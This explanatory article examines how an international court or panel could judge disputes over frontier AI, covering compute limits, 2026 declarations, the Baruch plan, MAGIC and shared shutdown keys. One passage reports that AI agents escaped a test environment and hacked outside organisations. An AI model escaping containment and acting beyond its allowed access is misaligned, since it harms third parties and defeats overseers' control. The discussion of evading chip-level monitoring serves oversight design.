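# International bodies with authority to judge disputes over frontier AI development

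## What would an international body judge about frontier AI?

An international adjudicative body for frontier AI would be a court, council or panel with recognised power to settle disputes about the safety of the most capable AI systems. It would hear the parties, apply rules that already bound them, and issue a legally binding decision. It would not build, run or switch off AI systems. As of December 2026 no such body exists, and governments have only begun to discuss international institutions for frontier AI. International law mainly binds states, but private companies own most of the specialised hardware, so the judges would often have to settle disputes between governments over machines that neither owns.

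### The technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. In 2026 these systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast quantities of text, images and computer code and can then write, reason, program and operate other software for a user. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop them. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later.

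The main thing a developer owns at the end of the work is a set of model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Weights are easy to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, or train it further and remove its safeguards.

A training run is the process that sets the weights. The hardware feeds examples through the model, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. This takes a great deal of compute, which means both the specialised chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they perform. Engineers measure that calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

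A FLOP threshold is a legal limit stated as the total number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would ban training above a threshold outright.

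Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because an outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of the training run can roughly check a developer's figure. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 10²⁵, operations. The same total can be estimated from the hardware, since 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days. The weakness of a compute threshold is that developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability as training methods improve.

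### Adjudication and its neighbours

Adjudication means deciding a dispute between parties by applying rules that existed beforehand, considering evidence and argument, and giving reasons for the decision. Adjudicative authority is the recognised power to make such decisions binding on the parties. An example shows how adjudication differs from several similar activities. Suppose that States A and B have agreed on a limit of 10²⁵ operations, and A suspects that a company in B has exceeded it.

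In negotiation, the two governments talk until they reach a bargain, which can be anything they both accept, even if it ignores the limit. In mediation, a third party helps them talk and may suggest terms, which either side can refuse. In inspection, someone visits the data centre, counts the chips and reads the logs, as inspectors from the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies do in their fields. An inspector can report that 20,000 chips ran for two months, but whether that is a breach depends on what the agreement means. Regulation sets the limit, or changes it for everyone from next year. Operation, or operational control, is the practical ability to train, run, change, hold or shut down the system or its hardware, so whoever has it could stop the run. An adjudicator hears A and B, decides whether B broke the limit as it stood at the time, and explains why.

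Real institutions mix these activities. Like a judge, a regulator that refuses a licence applies a rule to a single case, but it usually wrote the rule and gathered the evidence itself. Independence from both tasks is much of what parties want from a judge.

### Five kinds of dispute

The simplest complaint to state is an alleged breach of a training limit. In the case above, A points to 20,000 chips that ran for 60 days. At the rate given earlier, they could have performed about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the limit. B replies that the chips spent half of that time serving customers and the other half training three separate models, each lawful at roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The judges must first decide what the chips were doing, which is a question of fact. If the three models shared data and one started from the weights of another, the judges must also decide whether there were three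 training runs or one, a question of law that counting chips cannot settle.

A state could also breach an agreement by making a false or incomplete declaration, even if it has trained no AI models. Suppose the agreement requires each state to declare every large cluster of AI chips. State B declares 30,000 chips at a site, but the exporter recorded sales of 50,000. The missing chips may be in storage or in a hidden hall, or B may have passed on in good faith a figure the company gave it. A tribunal would have to decide whether the gap is large enough to matter and whether an honest mistake counts as a breach.

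An international body would also judge contested claims that a system is safe enough. Developers increasingly make such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a developer in country A argues that its model cannot break into a well-defended computer network without human help, but a testing institute in country B gives the same model better tools and watches it succeed. They may both be reporting their tests honestly. Their dispute is about what the model will do in the future and how much risk is acceptable, and they may never have agreed on the second question. Governments are open about such differences. After an international meeting on AI in November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews'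 *International security of the AI* (2026).

Of the disputes an international body might judge, one over cross-border harm has come closest to happening. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository for AI software, and Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked outside organisations during tests. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, so American law can deal with most of what happened between them. If the agents had disabled a hospital network in another country, that country's government might have claimed compensation from the United States. It would have had to show that the agents caused the damage and that the United States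 had failed in some duty of its own.

The last kind is a complaint that another state overreacted to a suspected breach. State A might believe that state B is hiding a training run, and respond by stopping chip deliveries that a treaty requires it to allow, or by sabotaging the data centre. International law permits some otherwise unlawful acts, called countermeasures, in response to another state's breach. They must be proportionate, and a state that was wrong about the breach is responsible for what it did. B would therefore ask the judges to decide whether there was a breach and whether A's response went too far.

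A dispute in November 2026 came close to this pattern. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November and that two Chinese ministries objected. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a report on the news aggregator Head Topics, adds that the rule requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures. But Washington was competing, not responding to a breach of any AI agreement, so a tribunal with power over AI safety disputes would probably have had to send the complaint elsewhere.

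### What governments had agreed by late 2026

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations in New York. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Verification here means the methods one party uses to check whether another is keeping to agreed rules.

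None of these functions includes the power to decide disputes. Setting standards is regulation, verification is inspection, and a meeting of states is negotiation. But convening states because a model has crossed a threshold requires someone to determine that it has, and the developer or its government may well disagree. The signatories did not assign that task to anyone. They also did not define the thresholds, as *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out, and their call is not binding.

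Twenty-two leaders signed the declaration at its launch. The Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives the number of countries as 20, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 a day later. Two people signed for Finland and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which may explain the difference. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France and India had not signed by 24 September, according to the French-language report *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (ChannelNews, 2026). ChannelNews suspected that some of them would rather lead an initiative than join one. Britain's prime minister preferred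 to work on standards through the G20 group of large economies, which his country chairs in 2027.

The sponsors have not settled on a form. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*, a Romanian article citing Stubb's remarks to Politico, reports that he also likes that model and would place the body within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely for its UN label. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to the whole approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a treaty would take years while the companies carried on, and that the European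 Union and the United States could already enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking. His argument is strong for harm done by a known company, but domestic courts can do little about one government's claim that another has lied in a declaration.

France produced its own text on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and compliance with strict safety standards, under the oversight of "competent national authorities", so two authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The published versions also differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and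 security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Canadian version omits the word. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Three days after the call, Britain and Norway signed a statement on AI cooperation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law", so a judge would have nothing in it to apply.

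The United Nations already has two bodies for AI, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks and may not prescribe policy. Its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, came out on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian launch (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting at which governments, companies and other groups exchange views. Neither body can decide a dispute, although a tribunal might one day use the panel's reports as evidence. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, he too asked for verification that would let states check one another's commitments. The proposals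 that ChannelNews quotes do not provide for anyone to rule on the results of those checks.

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in Washington on 29 September. (The US government now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. It describes four layers of control: technical monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. All four are voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that there is no government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. An auditor can tell a company that its controls are failing, but none of the four layers gives anyone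 power to decide a dispute between the company and an outsider, including a foreign state.

Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two countries announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents, after their presidents met in September. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the dialogue's aims before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November. According to the summary in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the two sides want to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents. These are tasks for diplomats, and none involves a power to decide disputes. If Beijing disbelieved an American account of an incident, the two governments could discuss it, but no third party would rule on it.

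After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An oral promise can be binding under international law, but a tribunal would first have to establish what the two men said. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. Trump, whose country is home to most of the leading developers, has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which would almost certainly include a court with binding power over American AI companies.

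## Why give a body power to judge AI systems but not to run them?

There are three main arguments for letting an international body judge frontier AI systems but not run them or switch them off, even though this makes the body weaker. First, a body that runs AI systems would end up judging its own conduct. Second, whoever holds model weights or shutdown switches gains a great deal of power and becomes a target for thieves. Third, governments will more readily let an outsider judge them than hand over their most valuable technology.

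Suppose an international laboratory trains a model that escapes from a test and disables a hospital network in state A, and A demands compensation. If the laboratory's governing council also hears disputes, A must ask the defendant for a ruling. The council would have a conflict of interest even if nothing had gone wrong, because it would also decide which outside projects are too dangerous to allow, and forbidding one would remove a competitor. The organisation could appoint its own independent judges, as many international organisations do for staff disputes, but this would help only because it separates the judges from the managers. The conflict of interest is therefore a good reason to keep judges independent of an operator, but it does not show that there should be no international operator.

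Theft would do far more harm if the body held model weights, because a spy could copy the model itself and not just the trade secrets in a court's files. An attacker with a stolen shutdown key could turn off every service that depends on the chips, and even the rightful holder could threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute. One argument for letting the body run AI systems is that a few companies already hold this power. The MIRI draft mentioned earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that if a private company built an AI far beyond human ability, perhaps one to ten people would control it. A single guarded site might also be harder to steal from than half a dozen commercial ones. Keeping the weights from the judges avoids creating another copy to steal, but it does not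 protect the copies that companies hold.

What governments will accept is the hardest of the three to establish. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects states to want a way out of any agreement, since their view of AI's risks may change quickly, and to be more likely to break one that takes too much of their sovereignty. But being judged raises the same worry about sovereignty. Finke argues that if a council of experts had to approve any loosening of a training limit, governments that weighed the risks differently would see its verdict as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join. Finke also points out that states accepted nuclear inspections, an unprecedented level of outside control, because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. A government that feared AI enough might accept much more outside control than a court.

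### What a judge without a switch gives up

Courts depend on other people to carry out their rulings. Police and prison officers routinely follow a national judge's orders, but no international police force is ready to enter a data centre. If the government concerned refuses to act, the chips keep running. A treaty could give people other than the judges the power to switch off the chips, and oblige them to act on the court's rulings. This is the best answer to the objection that a court can't enforce its own rulings, but it still requires somebody to have that power.

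Courts are also slow. A company with the 10,000 chips from the earlier example could finish twelve training runs of 10²⁵ operations while a court took a year to rule. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue that examining a system after development is too late, because its abilities may grow rapidly during training. They want overseers who can stop a run. Emergency orders can cut the wait from years to weeks, but they can't undo the copying of model weights.

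The objection that a judge knows too little was also raised about atomic energy. In March 1946 a board of consultants to the US State Department published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the board, and its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The report concluded that a controlling agency must know as much about the work as the people doing it, because an inspector cannot search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. The same is true of AI, where developers change their training methods often and keep many of them secret.

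A judge can manage with less knowledge than an inspector, because an inspector has to find whatever a state is hiding, while a judge decides one dispute in which each side uses its own experts to attack the other's account. But if neither the inspectors nor the other governments understand a new training method, nobody will know there is a case to bring.

### The nuclear plans of 1946

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but gave up. Most of the steps in making nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes are also steps in making a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what a government intended. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank in a foreign country, and the consultants doubted that able people would want such dreary work. Worse, each government would have a reason to cheat because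 it would suspect its rivals of cheating.

So Barnard and colleagues proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, should do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the plants that made material suitable for bombs. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that nobody could surprise it. Governments and companies could still run small research reactors, prepare radioactive materials for medicine and industry and, in time, build power stations. They would need a licence from the Authority for these activities and would lease its fuel, treated beforehand to make it harder to use in a weapon. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country gained an advantage by having them on its soil.

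This arrangement would have made cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is illegal, whatever its owner means to do with the metal. An AI agreement could achieve some of this clarity without international ownership by banning all training above a certain size. But banning an activity also means losing its benefits, and the consultants wanted the world to have nuclear power.

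Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as American delegate, took a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, Oppenheimer had done most to shape the original. Baruch kept its main idea and asked for "managerial control or ownership" of all dangerous nuclear activities, but his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), put much more weight on punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or interfering with the Authority. He also insisted that no great power should be able to use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator. He argued that there would be no time for long discussion, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those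 it had until the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones. The veto would stay. Moscow also objected to its nuclear industry being owned and managed by a foreign authority in which it expected the United States and its friends to have a majority. When the commission voted at the end of December, ten members supported the American plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. Soviet opposition then stopped the plan in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) describes the plan as both revolutionary and a failure.

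The history only partly supports the idea that states will accept a judge but not an owner. Moscow refused to give up its veto as well as its mines, and the veto protected it from punishment, not from ownership. Perhaps no plan would have worked. According to the introduction to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

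### One laboratory for the world

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the closest equivalent for AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Hausenloy and colleagues would make it the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's figure. Cloud-computing companies, which rent out data-centre capacity and already track how much their customers use, would enforce the ban under national law. Members would also monitor the trade in AI chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

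Inside MAGIC, researchers would start from models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for safer designs. They would move on to more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries. The proposal does not specify an outsider to check the proof of safety, even though MAGIC's own staff would have built the system and their project's future would depend on the result. The proposal accepts that a separate auditing body could complement MAGIC, which would provide some of the missing independence.

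The consortium would have to be one of the most secure places on Earth, with computers cut off from the internet, staff who each knew only part of the work, and prison for anyone who leaked it. The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, as evidence that even 130,000 people can keep a secret, but Klaus Fuchs, one of the project's physicists, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. MAGIC would also have to protect its methods as well as its model weights. Its safety research might produce ways to get the same ability from smaller models, and the proposal warns that these methods could make the largest existing models much more powerful if they leaked.

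MAGIC's monopoly would also be harder to keep than the Atomic Development Authority's would have been. Nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and no discovery was likely to change that. But any limit on compute, including MAGIC's threshold, weakens as training methods improve. The MAGIC proposal calls for lowering the threshold over time, which would bring more and more ordinary computing under the ban.

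*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that adopts the proposal, also gives MAGIC the job of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. The consortium would then be the only lawful developer and would help enforce its own monopoly. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, treats joint research and the enforcement of restrictions as separate models, and leaves open whether advanced AI needs an institution that combines them. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would agree to this. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would start with their own bans and later turn them into a treaty.

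### A ladder of powers

Several powers fall between those of a court that gives advice and those of an agency that owns the laboratory. A useful way to compare them is to ask what would happen to the chips if the body used each one and nobody else did anything.

| Power | What the body can do | What happens if nobody else acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion | Explain what the law requires, without binding anyone | The chips keep running |
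| Binding finding | Decide that a state has broken the rules | The chips keep running, but the breach is now legally settled |
| Binding order | Require a state to stop a training run | The chips keep running, and the state commits a further breach |
| Veto over a licence | Refuse legal permission for a run | The company can still start the run, but unlawfully |
| One of several keys | Withhold a code that the chips need | The chips may stop, depending on how many codes they need |
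| Remote shutdown | Disable the chips from a distance | The chips stop |
| Ownership | Train, run, change or delete the system | The body does whatever it decides to do |

A body has operational control if it holds the keys or any greater power, because it can then affect the machines directly. Lesser powers change only what people may lawfully do, and someone else has to act before anything changes in the data centre. The second and third rows are adjudication. An advisory opinion binds nobody, and a veto over licences is closer to regulation, although it still leaves others in control of the machines.

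Even if a company always obeys, a court's order to shut down chips differs from a switch the court controls, because people have to carry out the order. They can ask whether it is genuine, point out that the chips also serve a hospital, or appeal. A thief who steals the court's seal can forge an order, but still has to fool someone to stop any chips. The drawback of this safeguard is that the same people can also refuse a valid order.

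Licences are harder to classify because a body can block a run by not answering an application. A law-abiding company would wait, so a slow regulator could hold up the whole industry without touching a machine. That is a great deal of power, but it remains legal power as long as the chips would work without the licence. If engineers built chips that checked for a digital licence before each run, refusing the licence would stop the machine, giving the regulator direct control over it. The kind of power a regulator has therefore depends on how the hardware works, whatever a treaty calls it.

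### Remote shutdown and shared keys

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines powers from several rows of the table. Inspectors from the United States and China could each refuse to approve a medium-sized training run, and a technical body could order a pause. Companies could keep ownership of their chips. But one of the possible methods in Article VII for checking how chips are used is a remote mechanism that would let an Executive Council disable them "if compliance cannot be verified". The Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, would not need to find that anyone had broken a rule.

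This is operational control, and Article XI has the same Council adjudicate complaints. A third country whose chips the Council had disabled would therefore have to complain to the Council. The Council decides by consensus, so either member could presumably block a finding against itself, but other countries could not. The draft thus has the conflict of interest described at the start of this section, even though the Council would own no chips.

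Scher and colleagues keep these powers together so that rulings come quickly. Their draft also lets states sabotage or even bomb facilities as a last resort, and they hope governments will wait for a ruling first if it takes only hours or days. A separate court might be too slow. But the Council could keep its power to shut systems down while independent judges took over the disputes and reviewed each shutdown afterwards. If the judges worked quickly and the Council obeyed them, a company would lose only days of business to a mistaken shutdown.

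The switch would also have to work. According to the paper, owners could probably get around the remote monitoring technology available in 2025. Drawing on an earlier study, the paper estimates that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand secret tampering by a capable government, plus time to install them. It proposes relying until then on inspectors at the site or on keeping the chips turned off.

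Finke describes a proposal in which governments that are party to an agreement hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. A simple version would use chips that stop working unless they regularly receive secret codes from the key holders.

The more codes a chip needs, the fewer states it takes to stop it. Suppose that *n* states hold one code each and that a chip runs if it receives any *k* of them. Then any *k* states can keep it running, and it takes *n* − *k* + 1 states to stop it. With five states and all five codes required, one state can stop the chips alone, as in Finke's description. If three codes are enough, it takes three states to stop the chips, and a state that breaks the rules can keep its chips running with the help of two allies.

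The court doesn't need to hold a key in either version. The states have operational control over one another's hardware, and the judges can decide whether a state was entitled to withhold its key. But the number of keys required affects which rulings are easy to carry out. If the chips need all five keys and the judges find a breach, any one state can enforce the ruling by withholding its key. If they find no breach, a single state that still refuses its key can keep the chips off. When three keys are enough, the other states can restart the chips without that state, but stopping a violator takes more cooperation.

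Giving the court its own key to the chips would let it enforce some of its rulings directly. But the judges would have to decide whether to renew the chips' code every time it ran out, including before they had heard the case. If they wrongly withheld the code, the injured state would have to sue the court. Spies would also have a new reason to break into the court.

Finke hopes that engineers will build hardware that can enforce an agreement, but he assumes in his analysis that states do not have it. Without it, he argues, a great power's main reason to comply is that a violation would damage its reputation.

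## What gives a tribunal authority over states that could ignore it?

A court that cannot enforce its rulings can still end a dispute if the loser obeys. In *Courts* (1981), the American political scientist Martin Shapiro explained why the loser may refuse. He traced courts to a practice common to most societies, in which two people who cannot settle a quarrel ask a third for help. This works while both think the third person is neutral, but once that person decides for one side, the loser sees two against one.

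In the simplest form of adjudication, the disputants choose both the judge and the rule the judge will apply, so the loser cannot easily complain about either. In a national court, the government appoints the judge and the legislature passes the law, and the defendant has personally agreed to neither. Shapiro thought that courts often make this easier to accept, for instance by giving each side part of what it wants or letting the loser appeal. An international tribunal relies almost entirely on the parties' acceptance, so what they agreed to at the start matters much more.

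A state may reject a ruling even after agreeing to arbitration. *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) describes a dispute over the Rio Grande, which forms part of the border between Mexico and the United States. Under the two countries' treaties, the border moved if the river slowly wore away one bank, but stayed where it was if the river suddenly changed course. After a flood in 1864, both countries claimed a piece of land called the Chamizal Tract, and nobody had good records of where the river had been. In 1911 arbitrators gave the United States the part that erosion had moved and Mexico the part that the flood had moved. The United States rejected the award, saying the arbitrators had disobeyed their instructions. The two countries did not settle the dispute until 1963.

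The hardest test of an AI tribunal's authority would be a ruling against the United States or China in a case brought by a country with no frontier developer. For example, the United States, China and Kenya might all join a treaty that limits training runs, and Kenya might then complain that an American company had exceeded the limit and that the US government had let it do so. If the judges agreed and ordered the United States to stop the run, Kenya could not stop it themselves, nor could it threaten to break the limit in return, because it has no frontier laboratory.

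### Consent

Legally, Washington must obey a tribunal because it agreed to. States can consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, in three ways. Two states can send the court an existing dispute. They can sign a treaty with a clause that sends future disputes about it to the court. Or a state can declare that it accepts the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general, with any other state that has done the same. A treaty clause or a general declaration gives the court compulsory jurisdiction, the power to hear a case without the respondent's fresh consent to that case. Neither the United States nor China has a general declaration in force, so Kenya would need a clause in the AI treaty to bring a case against either without that consent.

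With such a clause, Kenya can argue that the United States helped to write the limit and accepted the judges in advance. But governments consent before they know which cases will come, and they may regret it. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its ports and attacking its facilities, Washington announced that it no longer accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes in Central America. As Posner and Yoo explain, the United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice of any withdrawal, and the judges held it to that promise. They ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, and the United States ignored the ruling. China likewise rejected a 2016 ruling for the Philippines on the South China Sea, although it had joined the treaty that provided for the arbitration.

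A state that consents can also dispute what it consented to. If the judges treat three linked training runs as one, the United States could say that it had agreed to a limit on single runs and that the judges had invented a different one. It made much the same complaint about the Chamizal award. Careful drafting would make the complaint less plausible, though no treaty can foresee every training method. And if the United States never joined the treaty, which seems more likely given its government's position in 2026, it would not have consented at all.

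### Reasons to obey

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if its subjects are likely to do what they already have reason to do more successfully by following its directives than by acting on their own judgement. On this view, authority does not have to rest on consent. One of his examples is two people who take their dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator weighs the reasons that apply to them, and they should then treat the decision as replacing those reasons. The arbitrator does nothing for them if each weighs everything again and obeys only when the answer comes out the same.

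The United States has some reasons of its own to keep to the limit in the Kenyan case. It should avoid endangering other countries, and it wants China to hold back too. Whether obeying the ruling would serve these ends better than relying on its own judgment depends on what the judges had to decide. American government testers with access to a model might know far more than the judges about how dangerous it was. But the United States would be a poor judge of its own case if the question were whether three linked runs counted as one. The limit is also worth little unless the United States and China read it the same way, and neither will trust the other's reading.

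On Raz's view, the same tribunal can have authority over one state and not another, or only on some questions. Kenya has few ways to test a frontier model, so it might have good reason to accept the tribunal's view of almost everything. The United States might have good reason to accept only its reading of the treaty. This difference would be awkward for a court that is supposed to bind its members equally. It is also a reason to give the judges questions of treaty interpretation and leave as much of the technical assessment as possible to experts.

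Raz also distinguished large mistakes from clear ones. If a long column of whole numbers has a total containing a fraction, anyone can see the error, even if it is tiny, whereas an error of several thousand may go unnoticed until someone adds up the column again. He left open whether a clearly mistaken directive binds anyone. A ruling that applied a limit of 10²⁴ operations when the treaty set 10²⁵ would be clearly wrong. But if American experts repeated the whole risk assessment and reached a different answer, they would not have found a clear mistake, however much was at stake. Ignoring the ruling on that ground would defeat the purpose of having a judge.

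Raz's test sets out when a government ought to obey a tribunal. It does not predict what Washington would do, because a government may have good reasons to do something it does not want to do.

### Standards for global institutions

Other governments would also have to decide whether to support the ruling. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, proposed standards for making such decisions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They considered state consent too weak a test, because many governments do not represent their people, and full global democracy too strong, because no existing institution could pass it.

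Under their standards, democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and its conduct must roughly match its declared procedures and goals. It must also give outsiders enough reliable information to check these things, and let them challenge its goals as well as its performance.

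An AI tribunal could probably show that it was better than the alternatives. Without one, Kenya would have to hope that Washington and Beijing raised its complaint in their own dialogue, where Kenya has no seat. Matching conduct to declared goals would be harder. A tribunal that promised to treat all its members equally, but in ten years ruled only against small countries, would fail this test. The demand for information would be hardest to meet. Much of the evidence against the United States would consist of test results and data-centre records that it regards as secret, so the judges might be unable to show the public why their ruling was right, even if it was.

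The standards also treat the two great powers differently, since American consent counts towards the consent of democratic states and China's does not. If the United States withdrew after losing to Kenya, the tribunal would lose some of its legitimacy, though presumably not all of it if most other democracies stayed. Even if Germany or Japan would have decided the case differently, they would have a reason to back the ruling if the tribunal met the standards, and they could put pressure on Washington that Kenya could not.

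### In whose name?

German courts issue their judgments "in the name of the people", but international courts have no such formula. *In Whose Name?* (2014), by the lawyers Armin von Bogdandy and Ingo Venzke, examines what theirs should be. They argued that an international court's ruling shapes the law even for people whose governments took no part in the case, because later judges and governments rely on the court's interpretations. They called this public authority, and thought it needed a democratic justification as well as the consent of the parties.

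One answer is that international courts should speak in the name of the peoples and citizens whose freedom their rulings affect. This means giving more attention to how states choose judges, holding proceedings in public, letting outsiders make submissions and explaining decisions fully. National parliaments and courts can also provide a check when they decide how to carry out a ruling.

If the judges ruled in Kenya's case that linked training runs count as one, developers in France and South Korea would have to follow the same rule, and users everywhere might wait longer for new models. Many of these developers and users would want to be heard. American voters could object that foreign judges had overruled their elected government. But Kenyans had no vote for that government, and they would bear some of the risk if a dangerous model escaped. Both groups have a complaint under democratic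 theory, and the procedures that von Bogdandy and Venzke recommend would help the judges hear both but not decide which should prevail. The objection about overruling voters would be weaker if the ruling went against China, whose citizens do not choose their government in competitive elections, but that would be unlikely to persuade Beijing to accept the ruling.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

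Another way to make the system more democratic is to let ordinary people help write the rules. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Noema magazine, September 2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, proposed a global citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot to study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore takes up technology leaders' claim that "we" must decide AI's future and offers a plan for including the public in that "we".

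Landemore and two colleagues suggested a worldwide process in Fortune (2023). The United Nations would have the authority to start it, because they considered the UN the most likely source of global legitimacy. Experts in AI and public participation would help design and run it, alongside former members of citizens' assemblies from both rich and poor countries. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though it would begin with climate change. According to Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, the heads of AI companies may be best placed to run a global consultation, because their models could put the same questions to hundreds of millions of people in a week. A company could collect opinions this way, but few people would trust it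 to run a hearing about its own conduct.

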